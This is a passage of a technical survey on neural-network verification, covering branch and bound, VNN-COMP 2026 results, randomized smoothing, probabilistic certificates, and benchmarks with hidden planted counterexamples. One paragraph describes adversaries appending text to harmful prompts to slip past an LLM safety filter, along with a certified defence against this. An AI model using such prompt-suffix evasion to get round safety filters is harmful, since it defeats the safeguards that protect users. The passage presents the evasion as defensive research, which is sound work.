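| 0.82 | finds nothing | −0.84 | −0.02 | refuted at x = 0.82 |

In the last row, branch and bound finds the counterexample that the attack missed. The network is linear on each half, so the bound there is exact, and x = 0.82 attains it. Running the network at that point confirms the counterexample.

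### Splitting a larger network

Every ReLU is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, returning zero. Fixing every state picks out one of the regions on which the network is linear, and a linear program finds the lowest margin there. However, 100 ReLUs already have about $10^{30}$ combinations of states. A verifier therefore fixes one state at a time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, write S for the states fixed so far and use a bound

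$$\mathrm{LB}(S)\le\min\{m(x'): x'\in B_\infty(x,\varepsilon),\ \text{the ReLU states at }x'\text{ agree with }S\}$$

If LB(S) is positive, the verifier can discard S and every combination that extends it. It also never has to split a ReLU whose input has the same sign throughout the ball. In the toy network, choosing the state of ReLU(x) fixes the sign of x, which also determines the state of the other ReLU.

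Branch and bound also works for networks without ReLUs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that it can handle any network, given a suitable bounding function. Verifiers can also split on something other than the network's units. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verifies robustness against changes of any size to a few pixels. Five pixels of an MNIST image can be chosen in about 2.4 trillion ways, so the verifier splits the problem by sets of pixels. It hands the cases it can't split further to an exact solver, which returns an adversarial example if one exists. At five pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier tool.

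### An attack's distance as a starting bound

Mixed-integer solvers such as MIPVerify encode the state of a ReLU as a variable s that must be 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input z lies between known limits l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output y satisfies

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,s,\qquad y\le z-l\,(1-s)$$

Setting s = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting s = 1 forces y to equal z.

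Once an attack has found an adversarial example, a solver searching for the nearest one can ignore everything farther away. The smaller search region also narrows the limits l and u. Suppose a hidden unit receives x + 0.9. If x ranges from −1 to 1, the unit's input ranges from −0.1 to 1.9, so the solver needs a variable for whether the unit is active. With an adversarial example at 0.85, the solver only has to consider x from −0.85 to 0.85. The unit's input is then at least 0.05, so the unit is always active and the solver doesn't need the variable.

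When Marro and Lombardi built UG100, they gave MIPVerify their attack distances as upper limits on its search. They note that numerical differences can make the attack's distance deviate slightly from the solver's. The limit could then exclude the example it came from, and the solver might find no solution. To prevent this, they multiply the limit by a correction factor above 1. If the attack's distance is 0.0300 and the solver computes 0.0301 for the same example, a factor of 1.05 raises the limit to 0.0315, which includes the example. A larger factor than necessary only makes the solver take longer. Starting from an attack's distance doesn't bias the exact distance towards it, because the solver still has to prove that no nearer example exists.

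### Attacks guided by branch and bound

Branch and bound can also improve attacks. Zhang and colleagues developed BaB-Attack for inputs that ordinary attacks can't break and verifiers can't certify. A verifier usually splits the subproblem with the worst bound first, which produces a wide, shallow search tree. Adversarial examples are at the bottom of the tree, where every ReLU state is fixed, so BaB-Attack is designed to reach the bottom quickly.

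It splits several levels at once, discards the parts with positive bounds, and picks some of the others at random with probabilities

$$p_i\propto e^{-0.1\,\mathrm{LB}(S_i)}$$

A part with a bound of −30 is about 7.4 times as likely to be picked as one with a bound of −10. A very negative bound suggests that the part contains an adversarial example, although the bound may simply be loose.

BaB-Attack uses failed PGD runs to guide its search. It keeps a pool of the points that came closest to changing the class. If many of them share certain ReLU states, it fixes those states and focuses the search on the rest. It also takes individual points from the pool, frees some of their ReLU states, and searches the neighbourhood with a mixed-integer solver.

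Zhang's *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* describes tests of BaB-Attack on inputs that no verifier could certify and that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts could break. BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for some of them, about ten times faster than a mixed-integer solver. Those inputs had been undecided because the earlier attacks missed adversarial examples that existed. The verifier α,β-CROWN now includes BaB-Attack.

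### The rules of VNN-COMP 2026

The best comparison of verifiers is the yearly competition VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The instances form 30 benchmarks, with 3,373 in the regular track and 245 in an extended track that fewer teams chose. Many properties concern the local robustness of image classifiers, while others concern aircraft collision avoidance, power grids or controllers.

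A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect result, and gets nothing if it runs out of time or returns "unknown". The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same scoring for the competition a year earlier.

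One incorrect result cancels the points from 15 correct ones, so a tool that guesses gains points on average if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. They penalise a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 properties of vision transformers, a tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Ten of ACT's other results were incorrect. But no tool refuted any of the 200 properties, so the scoring could not distinguish sound proofs from guesses.

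### Three entrants

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal verifier that Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline. It runs the PGD attack and then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, two methods that enclose each ReLU between straight lines. It never splits the problem, so if the bounds are too loose, it returns "unknown".

SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, treats the network as a black box. It tries points spread evenly over the input region, then uses optimisation to search for the largest and smallest outputs. If the range of outputs it finds contains no violation, it returns "proved". This verdict is unsound because the true range may be wider, as stated in the tool's description. On the toy network with a budget of 0.82, a search that tried no point beyond 0.8 in either direction would wrongly return "proved".

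The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the same kind of linear bounds as SuperSimple with branch and bound on a graphics card. It also adds constraints that tighten the bounds, and uses a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks. These are the results on the regular track:

| Tool | Place | Refuted | Proved | Incorrect | No answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 | 208 | 2,344.0 |
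| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 | 1,808 | 665.3 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 355 | 204 | 2 | 2,812 | 450.8 |

α,β-CROWN also received credit for all 245 instances in the extended track, which brings its total to 3,409 of 3,618, or 94%. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 regular instances with no incorrect results.

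### How far a simple attack gets

SuperSimple refuted 85% as many properties as the winner but proved only 27% as many. A plain PGD attack thus does most of the work of refuting, while proofs usually need more than simple bounds. The overall figure flatters PGD somewhat, because 662 of the refutations come from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers. Without that benchmark, the shares are 66% and 24%. The results also vary a lot between benchmarks:

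| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple: refuted | SuperSimple: proved | α,β-CROWN: refuted | α,β-CROWN: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 662 | 161 | 662 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 33 | 0 | 33 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 35 | 0 | 38 | 139 |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 29 | 120 | 29 | 121 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 38 | 54 | 47 | 139 |

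On the malware classifiers, simple bounds were almost always enough, so that benchmark provides little evidence about the value of splitting. On the two image benchmarks, SuperSimple proved nothing. The lack of splitting may not be the only reason, since SuperSimple also ran without a graphics card and could have run out of time.

SuperSimple found 175 fewer counterexamples than the winner. Six benchmarks on which it solved nothing account for 95 of the difference. One of the six consists of traffic-sign networks that use the sign function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere and therefore useless to PGD. The winner refuted 36 properties there, and the third-placed tool refuted one. SoundnessBench, whose counterexamples are deliberately hidden, accounts for another 45 of the difference.

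### Did unsound proofs pay off?

SobolBox gained from its unsound verdicts. Both of its incorrect results were on a benchmark of image-generating networks, where they reduced its score to zero. If both were false proofs, about 1% of its "proved" verdicts were known to be wrong, far below the 1 in 16 at which guessing no longer raises the expected score. On the same assumption, SobolBox would have scored about 277 instead of 451 if it had never returned "proved".

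SobolBox's success depends on the number of inputs. All but one of its 204 credited proofs are on benchmarks whose networks have two to five effective inputs, few enough for a search to cover the region fairly densely. A CIFAR-10 image, by comparison, has 3,072 inputs. Even on the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs, SobolBox found only 203 of the 662 counterexamples that PGD found. The 1% figure is also a minimum, because a false proof counts as incorrect only if another tool finds a counterexample.

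This competition counts a claimed violation as incorrect if the counterexample is missing or invalid, even when the network does violate the property. A tool called Agate had 955 incorrect results, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that processed its counterexamples. Many of those results involved properties that were indeed violated.

### The remaining gap between attacks and certificates

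For networks trained to be certifiable, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is now fairly small. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained such networks with a method called AD-CERT, attacked them with AutoAttack and certified them with α,β-CROWN:

| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Gap in points |
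|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

The gap depends on the training method. Melis and colleagues also trained networks with De Palma's method, CC-DIST, in the same set-up, and the gap was 10.2 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 9.1 points on TinyImageNet. However, their CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 59.80%, while De Palma's own had 64.60% at the same perturbation size, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

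Kaulen trained six networks for a VNN-COMP benchmark with MTL-IBP, another recent method, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The results show how much of the gap comes from time limits.

| Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
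| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, as if every undecided image were robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy but could still be the more robust of the two. The 2,994 timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

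In the competition, 60 of these images formed a benchmark with a high share of difficult cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples for 11 images and proved 27 robust, while SuperSimple found counterexamples for 11 using plain PGD and proved none robust. Since plain PGD found as many counterexamples as the winner, many of the 22 images that α,β-CROWN left undecided may well be robust. This evidence is weak, however, because both tools rely partly on gradient attacks and could miss the same adversarial examples.

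Networks with ordinary adversarial training have a much larger gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. AD-CERT trains each network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". The CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 was 72.41% accurate under AutoAttack, but Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero because α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. This estimate is rough, since a verifier that could certify 20% of the images would still fail on all ten about 11% of the time.

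Certifiable networks give up accuracy for their small gap. At 8/255, the teacher classified 73.55% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 41.99% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.69% and 36.69% for the AD-CERT network. A specialised architecture called SortNet reaches a certified accuracy of 40.39% at this budget, well above that of the ReLU networks, but it does worse than AD-CERT at 2/255.

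Attacks also help to make these networks certifiable in the first place. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

Some training methods combine two loss terms, weighted by a coefficient α. The first is the loss on an adversarial example that PGD finds, which can't exceed the worst loss in the perturbation ball. The second comes from interval bounds and can't be lower than that worst loss. AD-CERT replaces the first term with one that compares the network's output on the adversarial example with a teacher network's output on the original image. When Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, accuracy rose both with and without an attack. Certified accuracy rose at first but then fell sharply, so the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy depends partly on the α that the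 trainer chooses.

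## What can be certified when exact verification is out of reach?

Complete verifiers have no single size limit. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put the limit for exact methods at about 100,000 activations (values computed inside the network). The results of α,β-CROWN at VNN-COMP 2026, which Ladner and colleagues report, go far beyond that for some networks:

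| Network | Parameters | Time limit per property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 20% |
| Traffic-sign networks with sign functions | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 20% |
| Fully connected networks, three image datasets | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 seconds | 25 | 127 | 16% |
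| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 39% |

The largest network, VGG-16, was the easiest to verify, partly because some of its properties allow changes to just one pixel, which leaves little to split. Vision transformers were the hardest despite being the smallest, because they use attention layers, like language models, and these are harder to bound than ReLUs. The comparison is not quite fair, because the residual-network and transformer benchmarks exclude images that a simple bound could already certify. Still, exact verification is now often possible for an image network with a few million parameters and a small perturbation budget, but not for a large transformer.

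When exact verification is out of reach, researchers instead certify an averaged version of the network, how often the network makes errors under random changes, or one part of a model. Some give only an estimate, without a certificate.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces the network f with a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f gives most often when one adds Gaussian noise to the input:

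$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose f returns class A on these noisy inputs with probability at least $p_A$, and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns A at every point closer to x, in the $\ell_2$ norm, than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

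The proof looks for the worst possible network. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs with it. Among all two-class classifiers that assign 90% of the original cloud to A, the one that loses most from this move has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with class B entirely on the far side. After the move, its share of A is

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

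For any network that starts at 90%, a move of 0.4 lowers the share to about 68% at worst, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50% at worst, the point at which the majority is lost. The argument doesn't depend on the network's layers or weights, so it works for networks of any size.

The formula is also tight, meaning that no method can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. A particular smoothed classifier may still be more robust than its certificate guarantees. The toy network from the first section returns A for |x| below 0.8 and B otherwise. With σ = 0.5, about 89% of the noisy copies of the input 0 get class A, which gives a certified radius of 0.61. The smoothed classifier doesn't change class until about 0.80. The certified radius is smaller because the formula covers the worst case, in which class B lies entirely on one side of the input, while here it lies on both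 sides.

None of this certifies f itself. Suppose the toy network also returned B on an interval of width 0.001 around x = 0.1. The share of A would barely change, and the certified radius would still be 0.61. That radius would be correct for g, but f would have an adversarial example at a distance of 0.1.

### What sampling costs

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and 100,000 more to get a lower confidence bound on its probability, then set $p_B$ to one minus that bound. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for each input. In the example above, 90,000 votes for A out of 100,000 would give a lower bound of about 0.897 and a radius of 0.63, so sampling reduces the radius only slightly.

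In randomized smoothing, estimating class probabilities from a finite sample reduces the certified radius more for very stable inputs. If all n noisy copies of an image receive the same class, the best available lower bound on that class's probability at error rate α is $\alpha^{1/n}$. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this limits the radius to about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, even for a network that returns the same class everywhere. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the best smoothed network for a radius of 0.5 had 49% certified accuracy at that radius and 67% accuracy on unaltered images. For a radius of 3.0, the best network had 12% and 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

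These are $\ell_2$ radii, which give only weak guarantees in the $\ell_\infty$ norm used for most results so far. An ImageNet input has 150,528 entries, so a radius of 0.5 allows every entry to change by only $0.5/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about a third of one brightness step. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes noise distributions that certify regions of other shapes, and a series of negative results on smoothing.

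### Attacking the smoothed classifier

An attack on g gives an upper bound on the distance to g's decision boundary, which can be compared with the lower bound given by the certified radius. In the toy example, the upper and lower bounds would be just over 0.80 and 0.61. An attack on f doesn't give an upper bound for g, because g's prediction can stay the same on an adversarial example that fools f, like the one at 0.1.

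The attacker has to average gradients over the noise, as with other randomised defences. Cohen and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with 1,000 noisy copies at each step, or 20,000 gradient computations per image. They searched beyond the certified radius R to see how loose it was. They point out that their attack is flawed because it maximises the average loss over the noisy copies, while changing g's prediction requires a wrong class to get more votes than the right one. A few copies with a huge loss can raise the average without changing the vote, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the true distance is much larger than R.

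One run of an ordinary network confirms an adversarial example, but a successful attack on g is harder to confirm because the class g returns has to be estimated from many runs. If the wrong class gets 51% of the votes and the right one 49%, establishing the winner with 99.9% confidence takes roughly 27,000 runs. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) avoids such borderline cases by rating an attack on g by the certified radius around the altered image within which g keeps returning the wrong class.

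An adversary can also make the prediction procedure abstain by making the top two classes nearly tied, and this can work slightly inside the certified radius. On unaltered ImageNet images, the procedure abstained on 12% with 100 noisy copies of each image and on 1% with 10,000.

### Rare errors and existing errors

Smoothing turns a probability into a worst-case guarantee, but it has to change the classifier to do so. Other methods leave the network unchanged and report the probability that a random perturbation causes an error. Readers can easily mistake that probability for a claim about whether an adversarial example exists.

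Suppose someone tries 10,000 random perturbations within the budget and the network makes no error. If each perturbation caused an error with probability p, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^{10000}$, which is below 5% for every p above 0.03%. So with 95% confidence, at most about 0.03% of random perturbations cause an error, though an adversarial example may still exist.

In high dimensions, a classifier can withstand almost all random perturbations and still have an adversarial example that is easy to find. Suppose a classifier adds up the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image and changes class when the total rises by 1,536ε, half the largest rise that an $\ell_\infty$ budget of ε allows. If we ignore the limits on brightness, raising every entry by ε changes the class, and a single gradient step finds this perturbation. A random perturbation raises some entries and lowers others, so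 the changes mostly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random numbers, shows that the probability of reaching 1,536ε this way is below $10^{-166}$, so no feasible number of random trials would reveal that the classifier isn't robust.

Webb and colleagues (2019) developed a method called multilevel splitting to estimate such small probabilities. It sets a series of decreasing margins and estimates how likely a perturbation that has reached one level is to reach the next. A probability of $10^{-12}$ then becomes a product of twelve factors of 0.1, each of which can be estimated from a modest sample. Cohen and colleagues considered the technique for their own estimates but decided against it because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees. If the sampler reaches a negative margin, it has found a counterexample and so has worked as an attack. If it stops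 earlier, the probability is presumably tiny, but a counterexample may still exist.

### A 5% tolerance

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022) argue in *PRoA* for a probabilistic guarantee because a guarantee against every perturbation is often too strict in practice, like expecting a wireless network never to lose a message. Their method, also called PRoA, covers changes that a vibrating camera might cause, such as rotation, shifting, scaling and blur. It certifies an image if fewer than 5% of random changes within a stated range could alter the label. For each sampled change, it checks whether any class score moves by at least half the gap between the top two scores. If none does, the label can't have changed.

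PRoA keeps sampling until the estimate is clearly above or below the tolerance. Because the results determine when sampling stops, the error margin must be wider than if the number of samples were fixed in advance. By PRoA's formula, an image with no failures needs about 3,800 samples for a certificate at 99.99% confidence, compared with 180 for a fixed number. However, the tester doesn't have to guess beforehand how many samples a difficult image will take. PRoA needs only the network's outputs, and on four large ImageNet networks it took between 4 and 71 seconds per image on average.

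The table shows results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on an ordinarily trained network. The grid search tried changes spread systematically over the whole range and counted an image only if the network classified every changed version correctly.

| Change | Correct under random changes | Certified by PRoA | Correct in grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by up to 30% | 89.6% | 77.5% | 62.8% |
| Scaling by up to 30% | 86.9% | 63.3% | 45.4% |
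| Rotation by up to 35° | 76.8% | 30.3% | 26.9% |

For shifts, the certified share is almost 15 points higher than the share that survived the grid search. A few of these extra images may be consistently misclassified, since PRoA compares the network's output with its own output on the original. But the network was right about 94% of the time under random changes in colour saturation, so such images can't account for the whole difference. Many of the others have both a certificate and a known counterexample, which is possible because the certificate only limits how common counterexamples are. The table's confidence level of $1-10^{-30}$ doesn't rule out counterexamples either, because it is confidence in the 5% figure.

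When the tolerance is zero, probabilistic robustness is not quite equivalent to deterministic robustness, although Zhang and colleagues write that it is. A single isolated adversarial example violates deterministic robustness but has probability zero in a continuous range. In any case, no finite sample can show that a rate is exactly zero.

For a vibrating camera, an engineer may only need to know that the error rate is small, provided that the random changes in the test resemble those on the road. But an adversary doesn't choose changes at random and needs only one counterexample.

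### Conformal verification

The verifiers NNV and n2v, which took part in VNN-COMP 2026, include a method based on conformal prediction for networks too large for their exact methods. To see the basic idea, suppose a tester draws 9,999 random perturbations, records the network's margin on each, and then draws one more. All 10,000 are equally likely to have the lowest margin, so the chance that the new one falls below all the others is at most 1 in 10,000. If the lowest recorded margin is positive, a new random perturbation will very probably leave the class unchanged.

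The argument holds for any network and any distribution of perturbations, which makes it attractive for large models. But the guarantee again covers only the next random perturbation, and the classifier that adds up 3,072 entries would pass this test essentially every time. Ladner and colleagues include the NNV team's caveat that the method provides only probabilistic guarantees.

### CLEVER and the dispute about it

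CLEVER, a score that Weng and colleagues published in 2018, estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the margin by an estimate of the margin's steepest slope in the ball. It draws many batches of random points, records the largest gradient in each batch, and fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate of the steepest slope.

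Like testing with random perturbations, CLEVER relies on random samples, which can miss a steeper slope somewhere in the ball. Its fitted distribution extrapolates beyond the largest sampled value, but only by assuming that unsampled slopes follow the same pattern. Goodfellow's staircase, described earlier, breaks this assumption.

Weng and colleagues replied later in 2018 with *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They combined the CLEVER score with BPDA, a method attackers use to get around staircase functions, so that the score reflects the network behind the staircase. They also derived a new bound for twice-differentiable networks, and CLEVER again estimates this bound by sampling.

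The reply deals with gradient masking that the evaluator knows about and can approximate. It doesn't answer Goodfellow's wider objection, because the score can still be too high without any warning. A CLEVER score may be above or below d\*, so it can't replace an attack's upper bound or a certificate's lower bound. It may still be useful for roughly comparing similar networks.

### Certificates for language models

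For language models, the certificates published so far cover small models, parts of larger ones, or a filter placed in front of the model. For example, α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 sentence-classifier properties at VNN-COMP 2026, but these properties concern only a small network with 128 hidden units, which classifies the list of numbers that a language model produces from each sentence. To define the allowed changes, the benchmark's developers generated misspellings, word substitutions and rephrasings of a sentence and took the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. A proof covers every point in the box, but a rephrasing that nobody generated may fall outside it, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

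*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) certifies small models that read a text word by word, and measures how the certified radius shrinks as the altered word moves farther away. In a first run on 50 documents, simple interval bounds collapsed on two standard recurrent networks, the GRU and the LSTM. A tighter method did better, but its radius also shrank over distances far shorter than the texts modern language models read. At 1,024 words, it kept at least a tenth of its original radius on 24% of documents for the LSTM and on none for the GRU.

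Certification of transformers has reached individual layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of the attention in the model's first two layers. The perturbation is a small numerical change inside the model, not an edit to the text. In the second layer, at a perturbation of 0.001, the new method certified 47.9% of the cases by one criterion, while CROWN certified 0.2%.

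*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) considers every combination of synonyms for the words in a sentence. It certifies how closely a simpler, more readable network imitates one layer of the model, rather than certifying the model's answer. Researchers use such stand-ins to interpret what the model is doing. Attacks give a lower bound on the largest deviation between the stand-in and the layer, and a verifier gives an upper bound. Both bounds rise in GPT-2's later layers. The rise in the lower bound shows that the stand-ins get worse there, whereas a rise in the upper bound alone might have been due to the verifier's imprecision.

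Existing verifiers can't propagate the set of synonyms through the entire model, so Ladner and Althoff build a separate set for each layer from the internal values that altered sentences produce there. Each proof holds only for values inside that layer's set, and nothing yet guarantees that every allowed sentence produces values inside it. Joining the proofs would require each block's outputs to fit within the next block's input set, but at layer 6 the sets were still about five times too small. Replacing a single word with a synonym also changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases, and even a better verifier could not certify those predictions as robust.

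A guarantee is sometimes easier to get for a filter. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* considers an adversary who adds text to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. The paper's procedure deletes parts of the incoming prompt and runs the filter on every shortened version. If one version is the original request and the filter recognises it as harmful, the procedure catches the prompt, whatever the adversary added. Covering up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) added at the end of a prompt takes 21 checks, but covering up to three tokens added anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes 166,751. The guarantee doesn't cover rephrasing, because deleting words from a rephrased request won't bring back the original.

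Attacks therefore remain the main way to evaluate language models. They work on the complete model and often need only its outputs. An attacker can try any change to the text, while a certificate needs a precise set of allowed changes, and nobody has a precise definition of "all sentences with the same meaning". Errors are also harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. A verifier can express a misclassified image as a negative margin, but it would need a formula that recognises every form a harmful answer can take. An attacker only has to produce one answer that a person would call harmful.

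## How are attacks used to test certificates and verifiers?

Attacks can also test existing certificates. An adversarial example inside the certified radius proves the certificate false, and one outside it sets an upper limit on any correct radius. Searching inside the radius is useful because verifiers are complicated programs, and some have had serious bugs.

### Proofs that nobody could refute

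VNN-COMP 2023 included a benchmark of vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. Its designers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, had removed the images for which PGD with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example. The verifier Marabou reported proving every property in the benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou relied on. The other tools couldn't expose the error during the competition because none of them found a counterexample to any property.

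Removing images with known adversarial examples makes a benchmark harder, but it also removes the cases that could catch a faulty verifier. The designers of one benchmark filtered this way acknowledge this in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues. No tool could refute ACT's 200 proofs on that benchmark in 2026. For their CIFAR-100 benchmark, the same designers deliberately kept some images with known adversarial examples, which make up about 18% of the total.

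Counterexamples that PGD finds easily are of limited use for testing a verifier, because the verifier's own attack finds them before the verifier reaches the code that might contain a bug. A better test case has a counterexample that the tester knows about but the verifier's attack misses.

### Planting a counterexample and hiding it

Zimmermann and colleagues planted adversarial examples to test attacks, so the examples didn't have to be hard to find. Zhou and colleagues train networks whose planted counterexamples are hidden from strong attacks. They use random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers, each with a random label of 0 or 1, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 or 0.5. For half of the inputs, they choose a random point near a corner of the norm ball, where every coordinate has moved by at least 98% of the budget. The network has to misclassify this point and classify the rest of the ball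 correctly.

The training loss has one part for each of these aims:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big\{0,\ f_{y_i}(x'_i)-f_{t_i}(x'_i)+\lambda\big\}\;+\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{2n}\frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{\delta\in W_i}L_{\text{CE}}(x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

In the first part, $x'_i$ is the planted point, $y_i$ the correct class and $t_i$ the wrong class the network should return there. (The paper prints the correct class's score at the original input instead of at the planted point, presumably by mistake, since that wouldn't ensure a misclassification.) With λ = 0.01, this part is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. If it leads by only 0.004, the loss is 0.006 and training widens the lead. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss would keep widening it without limit, and a large lead makes the point easier for an attack to find.

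The second part is adversarial training on all 2n inputs, both those with planted points and those without. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $W_i$ holds the perturbations that PGD found for input i in the last 300 rounds of training. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the newest perturbation, which failed here because the network kept losing its resistance to older perturbations as it learned to resist new ones.

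Both changes were necessary. With both, Zhou and colleagues hid an average of 5.8 to 10 of the 10 planted points on four convolutional networks. With cross-entropy in the first part, the average was at most 1.2. When they kept only the last perturbation or the last ten, they hid none.

### 206 counterexamples that strong attacks missed

The benchmark contains 26 small networks, including convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers. Each has ten inputs with a planted counterexample and ten without. All 260 planted points became counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues then attacked every input with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded the cases in which an attack found a counterexample. This left 206 of the 260 inputs with planted counterexamples (79%). On each of these, PGD had taken up to five million gradient steps without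 finding a counterexample, although one was known to exist.

The planted points are hard to find partly because they are so close to correctly classified inputs. Zhou and colleagues measured this distance on two networks by running PGD from each planted point until the class became correct again. The average was 0.00026 on a convolutional network with a budget of 0.5, and 0.00073 on a vision transformer with a budget of 0.2. PGD may not find the nearest correctly classified input, so the true distances may be smaller. The convolutional network has 25 input dimensions, so if the misclassified region were a cube extending 0.00026 from the planted point in each direction, it would fill about $10^{-82}$ of the norm ball. The real region may extend further in some directions.

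This is much stronger evidence against trusting failed attacks than a defence broken by a better-tuned PGD, because these attacks had no obvious flaw. But Zhou and colleagues trained the networks against PGD and then selected the cases that PGD and AutoAttack missed. The 79% is the success rate of their hiding method, and the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often such isolated counterexamples occur in networks not trained to contain them. The UG100 measurements, in which a pool of attacks did well, are better evidence on that question, at least for small networks.

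### Bugs in three verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the 206 cases with a limit of 100 seconds each. They included two versions of Marabou, from the 2023 and 2024 competitions. Since every case has a counterexample, every "proved" is a false proof. Three of the verifiers produced some:

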